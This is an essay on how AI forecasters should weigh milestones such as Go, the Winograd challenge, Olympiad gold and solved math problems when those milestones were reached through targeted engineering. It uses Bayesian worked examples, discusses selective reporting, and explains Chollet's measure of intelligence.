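# How forecasters should update on AI milestones reached through targeted engineering

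## Milestones, general capability and targeted engineering

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often choose a task in advance, called a *milestone*, and treat an AI system's success at it as a sign of progress. Milestones include beating the best human players at Go, passing examinations, and doing jobs such as driving a taxi. Forecasters mostly want to know how close machines are to the full range of human abilities. Nobody can measure this directly, so forecasters use tasks with a clear pass mark as a proxy.

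Engineers can often reach a milestone by working only on that task. A chess program can beat every person alive and be useless for anything but chess. So a forecaster has to decide how much a milestone should change their view of AI in general when the system that reached it was built, trained or equipped for that one task.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of milestones in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Other researchers were warning that a superhuman AI might destroy humanity, and Etzioni thought the worry premature. In an interview later that year, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he explained that he had tired of speculation about whether human-level AI could be five years away, and wanted to put the dispute on "a more empirical footing". He called his milestones canaries, after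 the birds that miners carried to warn them of bad air. There were four:

- a program that formulates its own learning problems, choosing what to learn, labelling the data and setting the measure of error;
- a car that drives itself as well as a person does;
- an AI doctor that interviews patients, considers complications and consults colleagues, as well as reading scans;
- a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

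Etzioni did not count Go, poker or the video game Quake III because, in his view, people had done most of the work of framing each problem and designing the solution. He called AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, "a human victory". He compared machine learning to feeding baby penguins, where the parent catches the fish and the chick only swallows it. His list therefore depends on separating tasks that engineers can solve by designing for them from tasks that he believed would require something broader.

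*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted much of the article, including that success at games is far from conclusive evidence that human-level AI is near. It objected to the word "empirical", arguing that Etzioni was guessing which technologies would come in which order, just as the people he criticised were, and had no historical data to draw on either. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on another forum, added the worry that if human-level AI comes soon after a canary falls, the warning will be too late to be much use.

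The complaint about guesswork has held up well, because nobody knew which tasks required generality. In the 1980s, Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for a problem whose solution would amount to building a general intelligence. *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, lists machine translation and computer vision as problems that have been given this label. Machine translation later became usable for many texts, but Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* points out that general intelligence still looked remote.

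The clearest case is Etzioni's own illustration of how little Alexa understood. He told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. The sentence is a variant of one in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as an improvement on the Turing test. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the bag instead of the trophy, so a program would seem to need common sense about sizes to get both versions right.

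*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces progress on the test. In 2016, the best of six entrants in a competition scored 58% on sixty related problems, only slightly better than guessing. In May 2019, a system scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. That November, three months before Etzioni's article came out, another scored 90.1%, close to the human score of about 92%. The successful systems were large language models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on sentences of the same kind. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that the problem of common sense remained open. They say they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine must do so too.

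In February 2011, before any program had passed the challenge, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of its organisers predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched. His warning therefore differs from the cycle that Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes, in which someone proposes a test, someone else writes a program that passes it, and everyone, once they understand the program, decides in hindsight that the test never required intelligence.

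Driving may be going through the same cycle. Etzioni picked it because it demands life-critical decisions in an unpredictable world. In October 2025, a Semafor columnist called Waymo's robotaxis astonishingly good drivers by human standards, and said in the same passage that good driving hardly takes intelligence at all.

### General capability and the degrees of targeting

*General capability* is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones the developers did not prepare for. Writers disagree over most parts of any such definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether a system must do the tasks out of the box or be able to learn them, and by scope, which ranges from anything at all to the important things humans can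 do.

The first axis matters more for milestones, which nearly always test what a system can do. Of Etzioni's four canaries, only the program that sets its own learning problems is a test of learning. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, partly because they come with a natural measure, the speed at which a system picks up a new task, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing list of benchmarks. If they are right, a forecaster who watches milestones is using what a system can do to infer how well it learns. That inference is reasonable for people, who mostly pass tests by learning the subject, but less reliable for a machine whose developers knew what the test would be.

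*Targeted engineering* is work aimed at one milestone: special code, special training data, practice on similar tasks, or a harness for the task. A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and gives it tools. Much of the practice now takes place in *RL environments* (RL is reinforcement learning), which are simulated tasks with an automatic grader, where a model tries repeatedly and receives a reward for success. Targeting comes in degrees, here from most to least:

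1. *A program written for one task.* Deep Blue mastered chess this way, and Chinook mastered checkers.
2. *A general learning method trained on one task.* AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman Go after three days of playing against itself.
3. *A general model in a harness built for the task.* A chatbot plays a video game through software, specific to that game, that turns the screen into a text map and logs where the player has been.
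4. *A general model trained on many similar tasks.* The language models that passed the Winograd test had practised on sentences of the same form.
5. *A general model nobody prepared for the task.* GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, did surprisingly well on some language benchmarks without fine-tuning.

Real systems mix these degrees. A model trained on thousands of programming exercises may also run in a harness built for programmers, and the choice of which degree to assign is then a matter of taste. It is also hard to establish that a model belongs at the bottom of the scale, because a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the test, or something close to it. Kocijan and colleagues report that Elazar and others named such leakage as one reason the Winograd scores overstated the models' ability. When Elazar's team tightened the training and scoring, performance fell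 significantly.

Preparation alone does not disqualify a learner from counting as generally capable. The LessWrong reply observed that OpenAI had given GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, little beyond a great deal of internet text, and that a human child gets far more spoon-feeding. The important factor seems to be how closely the preparation has to resemble the test before the learner can pass it.

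### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can usually recognise a single-task program or a single-task learner, since it does only one thing and its developers tend to describe the method. A harness is often visible too, at least when its developers publish the code. Practice on similar tasks is much harder to see, because laboratories seldom disclose what a model's training data contained, which RL environments it practised in, or how closely any of these resembled the benchmarks on which they report scores. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a model practised for a task, though this is the distinction on the scale that matters most for judging generality.

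Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the trade publication SemiAnalysis, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had used one base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from later stages of training, mainly RL. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge put the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply labelled data, at around $1 billion each, and thought most of it came from the big AI laboratories. The laboratories pay for questions and worked answers from doctors and PhDs, aimed at particular abilities, and for pixel-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb for models to practise on. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*, a letter from the education company deeplearning.ai, describes similar work inside the laboratories, where researchers may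 find, clean and paraphrase large amounts of text to make a model competent in a single programming language or a niche of healthcare.

Millidge also explains why observers tend to credit the resulting gains to scale. Newer models have had both more computing power and better-aimed data, and no laboratory has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data, so the two effects are hard to separate. His main example compares two models that anyone can download. By his account, Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, which he attributes almost entirely to data that resembles what people measure. The comparison is only suggestive, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and Millidge says he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. It would help to run the experiment he proposes, training a 2022 design and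 a 2025 design on data from each year with computing power held fixed.

### Two views, and the questions they answer

On the *limited-evidence view*, a targeted solution gives a forecaster little information about general capability, because much of the intelligence behind it came from the engineers. Etzioni, for example, noted that AlphaZero, which learned world-class Go within hours, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017, and that carrying a success from one narrow problem to the next took years of hard work. Second Thoughts applies the view in a proposed milestone for new theorems and scientific discoveries, which excludes anything that depends on a special-purpose system such as the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold. AlphaFold can be enormously useful to biologists without settling whether machines are becoming more capable in general.

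On the *accumulation view*, narrow solutions eventually add up to most of what people wanted from a general system. If a small team can make a general model good at a new task within weeks, it can do the same for the next task, and other teams can work alongside it. Goldfeder and colleagues were writing about definitions, not forecasting, but they give a reason to take this view seriously. They argue that humans are specialists too, and seem general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of modern computers. Human abilities are still extremely useful. The accumulation view depends on each solution taking little effort, however, so a milestone that took a large team several years does not support it.

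The limited-evidence view is about what this system can do, now that it has passed this test, while the accumulation view is about how capability comes about. Suppose three engineers spend two weeks building practice problems and a model then passes an accountancy examination. A forecaster can decline to infer that the model could pass a law examination, and also infer that anyone who tried could probably get a model to pass one in a few weeks. Both inferences are sound and compatible. How far each should move a forecast depends on how probable the result was with and without general capability. The real disagreement is over whether enough separately trained skills ever add up to the ability to do an accountant's job.

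Some writers go further than the limited-evidence view and argue that the *need* for targeting is evidence against generality. They rely more on what the laboratories do than on any solved milestone. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people start work without first rehearsing every piece of software they might use. If models were about to learn on the job in the same way, there would be no point in paying a supply chain of companies to build RL environments for web browsers and Excel. He infers that the laboratories expect their models to keep generalising poorly. Millidge reached a similar conclusion and moved his expected date for AGI slightly later.

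Patel considers the objection that teaching a common skill once, in training, is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. He grants this for browsers and terminals but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Whether spending on targeted training is strong evidence against general capability being near depends on whether laboratories have to do it or just find it worthwhile. Firms also send bright graduates on spreadsheet courses, which does not show that the graduates cannot learn. So the spending is some evidence, but probably weaker than Patel thinks.

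A narrow result can also count in favour of generality if the system behind it was built from general parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky read AlphaGo Zero this way in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He granted that the program clearly was not a general AI, but he was struck by how little of it was specific to Go. It used one neural network, with no hand-made features and no human games to learn from. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the play had improved. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate over how suddenly AI might advance, had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on special components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero seemed to fit that expectation poorly. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a later comment on the essay, thought that much the same applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, simple designs that beat more specialised programs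 without fine-tuning.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, which it can't do in a hospital ward. Still, the argument shows why "narrow" is too coarse a label for forecasters. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero each played a single board game better than any human champion, but only AlphaGo Zero used a method that engineers could apply to another game without starting over.

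## How knowing the route to a milestone changes the update

Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero should not move a forecast by the same amount. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out the difference. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance in favour for every four against. The forecaster multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

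new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3, so a positive result changes the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

The size of the update depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If the test came back positive for 9% of sick people and 3% of healthy ones, a positive result would be much rarer, but the patient's chance of being sick would still be 43%. This is easy to forget when a milestone is reached earlier than expected. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with the help of the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician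 just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a canary for dangerously advanced AI. Williams also considers the opposite reading, that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not carry over to much besides mathematics and coding. The 10% forecast shows that the proof was a surprise, but not which reading is right. To judge that, a forecaster has to estimate how much less likely the proof would have been if AI were superb at mathematics but mediocre at most other work than if its abilities were general.

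### One milestone, two routes

This example uses made-up numbers. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that general capability is near, say, within five years. If it is near, the forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 that by the end of next year a general system will have reached a certain milestone first, and 0.30 that targeted work will have. If it is not near, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.28. The example reduces the five degrees of targeting to two, but the arithmetic would work the same way with five.

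It helps to imagine 1,000 cases in these proportions:

| | General system solves it | Targeted work solves it | Nobody solves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability is near | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| General capability is not near | 16 | 224 | 560 | 800 |
| Share in which it is near | 88% | 21% | 3% | 20% |

Suppose the forecaster hears only that somebody has solved the milestone. General capability is near in 180 of the 420 cases where that happens, so the probability rises from 20% to 43%. This matches the patient's probability because the likelihood ratio is again 0.90/0.30. If the forecaster then learns that a general system solved it, the probability rises to 88%. If the forecaster instead learns that a team built a system for the task, the probability falls to 21%, because the likelihood ratio for a targeted solution is 0.30/0.28, or about 1.07.

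Statisticians call this effect *explaining away*. Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks* uses the standard example of a wet pavement. Wet pavement makes it more likely both that it has rained and that the sprinkler is on. Seeing that the sprinkler is on then makes rain less likely again. Here the solved milestone is the wet pavement, general capability is the rain, and targeted engineering is the sprinkler.

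Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, describe the limiting case. If the known cause was certain to produce the effect, the probability of the other cause returns to its starting value. The forecaster comes close to this, starting at 20% and finishing at 21%, because targeted work was about equally likely to succeed whether or not general capability was near. Cruz and colleagues also note that people tend to adjust in the right direction but by too little, so a forecaster who reads the headline before the technical report may well settle somewhere above 21%.

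Explaining away is weaker when the causes help each other. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, point out that confirming one cause can even raise the probability of another. Cruz and colleagues give the example of two mosquito species that rarely bite but, when they do, almost always bite together, so a bite from one is evidence of a bite from the other.

This matters a good deal for current AI because most targeted work now starts from a general model. The three engineers who spend two weeks preparing a model for an accountancy examination might have achieved nothing in that time with a weaker model. If so, the forecaster's 0.28 for a targeted solution without general capability nearby is too high. If the right figure is 0.10, the ratio becomes 3, and a targeted solution moves the estimate from 20% to 43% rather than to 21%. A chess program written by hand doesn't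 build on a strong base model, so something like the original 0.28 seems more reasonable for it.

### When a targeted success should lower the estimate

In the table, a targeted solution is very weak evidence that general capability is near, because 0.30 is only slightly larger than 0.28. It would be evidence against this if targeted work were less likely to reach the milestone first when general capability is near than when it is not.

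Suppose the forecaster believes that a nearly general system would usually pass this milestone before anyone had built a system specifically for it. If general capability is near, the probability of a solution is now 0.80 by the general route and only 0.10 by the targeted route. The other row stays at 0.02 and 0.28. The total probability of a solution has not changed in either row, so learning only that the milestone was solved still raises the estimate from 20% to 43%. But the likelihood ratio for a targeted solution is now 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36, so learning that the solution was targeted lowers the estimate from 20% to 8%. This is still higher than the 3% that would follow if nobody had solved the milestone.

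These likelihoods are sensible for a task that a generally capable worker would pick up without special preparation, such as Patel's example of navigating a web browser or Excel. They are much less sensible for Go, because engineers had plenty of reason to build a Go program regardless of the state of AI in general.

They also assume that developers would not prepare their models for the task if the models could already do it without help. If developers would prepare them anyway because it pays, 0.10 is too low. Much of the disagreement over Patel's argument is about this number. A forecaster who has not thought about it has little basis for treating a targeted success as evidence *against* generality, and should probably stay near the original 20%.

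### A separate update on accumulation

One event can bear on several hypotheses, with a different likelihood ratio for each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) wrote down two such updates in advance. He put the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16%. If it happened, Christiano expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40% (a likelihood ratio of 2), and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt advance, from 30% to 50% (a ratio of about 2.3). He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the smooth scaling of machine learning does.

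The accumulation view requires a separate calculation. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the forecaster gives the view a 30% chance of being right, and that a small team working on a milestone for a few weeks succeeds with probability 0.6 if the view is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Such a success has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. A failure would have a ratio of 0.4/0.8 and would lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%.

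So the same solved milestone moves the forecaster from 20% to 21% on whether general capability is near, and from 30% to 56% on how it will arrive. This lets a person hold both the limited-evidence view and the accumulation view, provided the solution really was cheap once somebody had paid for the data and the practice.

The two estimates can affect each other. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 34% chance that general capability is near if it arrives by accumulation, and a 14% chance if it doesn't. If the probability of accumulation is 30%, the overall chance that general capability is near is the original 20%. If the probability of accumulation rises to 56%, the overall chance rises to about 25%. So by making accumulation seem more likely, a targeted solution can bring the expected date of general capability somewhat closer, even though it is weak evidence that the system in question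 is general. The effect is modest here, and it disappears for anyone who thinks accumulation would be no faster than the alternatives.

### Failures that nobody reports

All of this assumes that the forecaster hears about failures as well as successes. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in January that people often don't hear about AI's failures on open problems. A company that makes no progress on a problem has little reason to announce it, and if it does, the news spreads less widely than news of a success. Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for recording both successes and failures on the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. According to their records, the true success rate of the models of the time was one or two percent, with most successes on the easier problems. With more than 600 problems open, that rate still produced a steady supply of impressive news.

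Success rates have since risen, though outsiders still learn them irregularly. In early September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten published solutions. In October the company released results on hundreds more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems posed, or 9%, compared with a 45% rate in an earlier announcement. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. These results are extraordinary, and forecasters can interpret them properly if they know that the model tried about 4,000 problems. Ten solutions from a dozen problems would have called for a different update than ten from the rumoured 500.

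How the reported facts were chosen can reverse the direction of an update. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer", a salesman who makes only true statements about a box but chooses which ones to make. A later essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives an example with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If the reporter chose which three flips to mention before seeing them, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability drops to 6%.

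The same correction applies to the forecaster's 56%. Suppose small teams at one laboratory try ten milestones, and the laboratory announces a single success if it has any. The forecaster has learned only that at least one of the ten attempts worked. If the accumulation view is right, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, which is almost 1. If it is wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.12, so the estimate rises from 30% to only 32%, instead of 56%.

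If the laboratory announces *every* success and the forecaster knows it made ten attempts, one announcement implies nine failures, and the estimate falls well below 1%. These figures exaggerate the effect because they treat the ten attempts as independent, but the correction is large enough that a forecaster should ask how many milestones a team tried before asking how impressive the solved one was.

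### Targets chosen because they looked easy

Even with a complete log of attempts, forecasters would have to account for how engineers choose what to attempt. Engineers prefer tasks with an automatic grader, plenty of practice material and early signs of progress. A small team may succeed on such tasks whether or not capability accumulates in general. The forecaster's 0.2 then rises towards 0.6, which moves the ratio towards 1.

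A task's reputation can hide how difficult it is. A problem may stay open for fifty years because hardly anybody tried it. In remarks reported by the news site The Decoder, Tao pointed out that the Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones had never received serious study.

The target can also change along the way. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude began by trying 650 ideas, and the success the company reported was a new lower bound on an easier, related question. The bound was a real result, but a forecaster who was watching for a proof of the hypothesis should have counted this attempt as a failure, at least until Alpöge's proof three months later.

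When outsiders name a milestone in advance, a success is less likely to be the best of many hidden attempts, because a laboratory can't pick the milestone after seeing what its model does well. But a famous milestone brings a lot of publicity to whoever reaches it, so the success is more likely to come from work aimed at that specific task.

### Many milestones, one method

Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios for several milestones if the results are independent of one another once a hypothesis is fixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Results from a single system rarely meet this condition. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the October results to one internal model, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.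 Whatever enabled the model to solve one of these problems probably helped with many of the others.

Suppose a forecaster hears only that three milestones have been solved. The first has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the estimate on general capability from 20% to 43%, as before. If the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the estimate would reach 87%.

But suppose the same model reached all three milestones. After the first, its chance of reaching each of the others is already high, perhaps 0.90 if general capability is near and 0.75 if it is not, so each further success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 4.3, which raises the estimate to 52%. Most of the apparent gain from the second and third milestones came from counting the same ability again.

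Further successes by one model are stronger evidence of general ability when the tasks differ widely. A model that has solved 300 open problems in mathematics provides little new evidence by solving another. If the same model then handled a long commercial negotiation well with no preparation, that could be strong evidence, because a system that was good only at mathematics would probably fail. Forecasters should give most weight to the first success of each new method and to successes in fields where the method had no obvious reason to work.

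### Not knowing the route

The table is for a forecaster who eventually finds out which column applies. Often the forecaster can only assign a probability that the solution was targeted, and the estimate should then fall between 21% and 88%. The 43% for "solved" is a weighted average of those two figures, based on a general system being responsible in 136 of the 420 solved cases, or about a third.

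The Olympiad medals that settled the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky show how evidence about a route can change. In 2022 Christiano planned to update on an AI winning gold, regardless of how it won. A reader who had served on the jury of another mathematics competition objected that in some years a dedicated program could do very well with standard techniques. He thought such a program might have scored 35 out of 42 on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem. Christiano found this plausible, so his single figure for "gold" covered cases that warranted quite different updates.

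In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company reached this result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Google DeepMind (2025) described more preparation. It had given its general model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of worked solutions, and hints on how to approach IMO problems. A forecaster reading that description could reasonably have treated the result as somewhat more targeted. The Decoder later added that, according to a DeepMind researcher, a version with no IMO problems or special instructions could reach the same score. This is a reason to treat the result as more general again, though the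 extra training in proof still counts as some targeting.

Even a forecaster who was certain of the route would not have been justified in using the table's ratio of 30 for a general solution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. It noted, for example, that in May Google's model had solved a problem from the American olympiad that was rated harder than any of the five. The sixth IMO problem was far harder, and both models failed it. So by July a general model had a good chance of reaching gold whether or not broader capability was near, and the table's 0.02 would have been much too low for this milestone.

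## Why a targeted solution may say little about general capability

In the worked example, a targeted solution barely changed the forecast, because engineers were about as likely to reach the milestone whether or not general capability was near. That is often a fair assumption. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or giving it enough practice, and that neither has to make the system any better at other things.

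### How developers buy skill

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table. A program stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it can master any game for which unlimited data is available. But however many entries it has, it generalises only as far as its measure of similarity allows.

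He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to such a table. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Observers can easily read too much general capability into a program's success at one task, because the same inference works well for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using general abilities that could have been used to learn something else. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. This is true of human players, and many researchers expected a champion program to need the same abilities.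 Deep Blue used a fast search instead. After it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers knew how to build a chess program but had learned very little about human thought.

Chollet attributes the intelligence in such a project to the engineers. If someone solves an IQ puzzle and writes the answer into a program, the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with the answer on it. Etzioni similarly described AlphaGo as a human victory, but Chollet applies the argument to systems that learn as well as to hand-written ones. Engineers who supply a million examples instead of a rule may still produce a system that is skilled at only one task.

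### What the developer already knew

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met:

- *No generalisation.* A noughts-and-crosses program has worked through every possible position, so nothing can surprise it.
- *Local generalisation.* An image classifier trained on many photos of cats and dogs can label new photos of cats and dogs.
- *Broad generalisation.* A robot can walk into a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee.
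- *Extreme generalisation.* A person can take up an entirely new kind of task that has only abstract features in common with anything they have done before.

In 2019 he put nearly all machine learning at the local level and thought that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of the broad level.

To place a system on this scale, an evaluator has to decide what counts as new. Machine learning systems are usually tested on examples they did not see in training. Chollet thinks this is too generous, because the developer may have seen those examples. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photos and writes rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has never seen the photos, so testing it on them would look like a test on new material. Chollet therefore treats the developer as part of the system, and gives credit only for handling situations that neither the program nor its developer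 had encountered. He calls this *developer-aware generalization*.

This standard is hard for a milestone to meet because the task is named in advance, so the developers know about it even if it is new to the model. The three engineers who prepared a model for the accountancy examination knew what type of question to expect and wrote practice problems to match. Although the actual questions were new to the model, passing shows local generalisation at most. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not help if developers know what all of them are, so Chollet kept some of the puzzles in ARC, his own benchmark, private.

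### The formal measure

Chollet turned the argument into a formula that separates a learner, which he calls an intelligent system, from the *skill program* it produces after practising a task. The program is then frozen and tested without the learner. The formula assigns skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. In AlphaGo Zero, the learner is the training procedure and the skill program is the finished Go network.

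The formula measures information by the length of computer programs. The *algorithmic complexity* of a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If part of the solution is already available, then what matters is how much remains to be written. In words, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

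The average covers a chosen *scope* of tasks, since Chollet does not believe anything is intelligent at all possible tasks. *Value* is how much the evaluator cares about each task, which he admits is subjective. *Skill* is the score that counts as solving the task.

*Priors* are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the learner contains before practice starts. Only knowledge that bears on the task counts, so a learner with a lot of irrelevant knowledge is barely penalized for it.

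*Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives during practice, added up step by step on the same scale. If a learner fails to absorb a lesson and has to receive it again, the formula counts it again, but repeating what a fast learner already knows adds nothing to the total.

*Generalisation difficulty* measures how much of the test solution somebody would still have to write, given the learner's starting state and the simplest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero. In an example from Chollet, the learner practises on two numbers, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails when the test presents −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label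 of the nearer one would have got it right. A good learner therefore has to retain more information than it needs to solve the practice examples.

Finally, *expected* means that the formula averages over the courses of practice the learner might go through, weighted by their probability. Courses that do not lead to a solution contribute nothing, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

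Suppose two learners get the same score on a task and so tie on a leaderboard (the figures here are invented). Engineers have built 80% of the solution into the first, which needs six passes through the remaining 20%. Its priors are 0.8 and its experience is 1.2. Little is left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty is, say, 0.1. Dividing that by the sum of priors and experience gives a ratio of 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. The second learner starts with 20% of the solution, learns the other 80% in one pass, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Its ratio is 0.6/1.0, or 0.6, which is twelve times as high.

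The formula penalises built-in knowledge twice, because that knowledge adds to a system's priors and reduces how much the system has to generalise. A team can therefore raise its system's score on a milestone while lowering the intelligence the formula assigns to it.

Nobody can work out these quantities for a real model, because algorithmic complexity is not computable in general and outsiders don't know what practice a commercial model had. Chollet acknowledges that the formula ignores how much computing power and energy a system uses. It is also one of many definitions of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

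Forecasters can best use the formula as a list of things to ask about before drawing broad conclusions from a score. Chollet says that a task score is the right measure when the task is all anyone wants done, so the formula does not show that skill gained through targeted engineering is worthless. His argument also leaves open how much effort the next task will take.

### The first-step fallacy

Decades earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related criticism, accusing AI researchers of a *first-step fallacy*, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell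 (2021) applies the criticism to Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, all of which people had hailed as steps towards general AI.

Of the systems on the list, Deep Blue led to little. But language models that descend from GPT-3's design now write software, discuss law and work on open problems in mathematics, so calling GPT-3 a step seems fair in retrospect. It is a fallacy to *assume* that a continuum exists, but that is no reason to think one doesn't, and a forecaster still needs some way to tell which milestones are steps toward general capability. The best-documented attempt to do this concerns AlphaGo Zero.

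### What AlphaGo Zero did without

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 relied heavily on human knowledge of Go. DeepMind had trained it on expert players' moves and given it hand-made features of the board. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, which it also judged by quickly playing games to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how AlphaGo Zero dropped the expert moves, hand-made features and quick games, and combined the two networks into one.

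AlphaGo Zero started with a single network whose settings were random. The network estimated how good each move in a position was and who was likely to win. A search procedure used these estimates to explore 1,600 lines of play before each move, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated through 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

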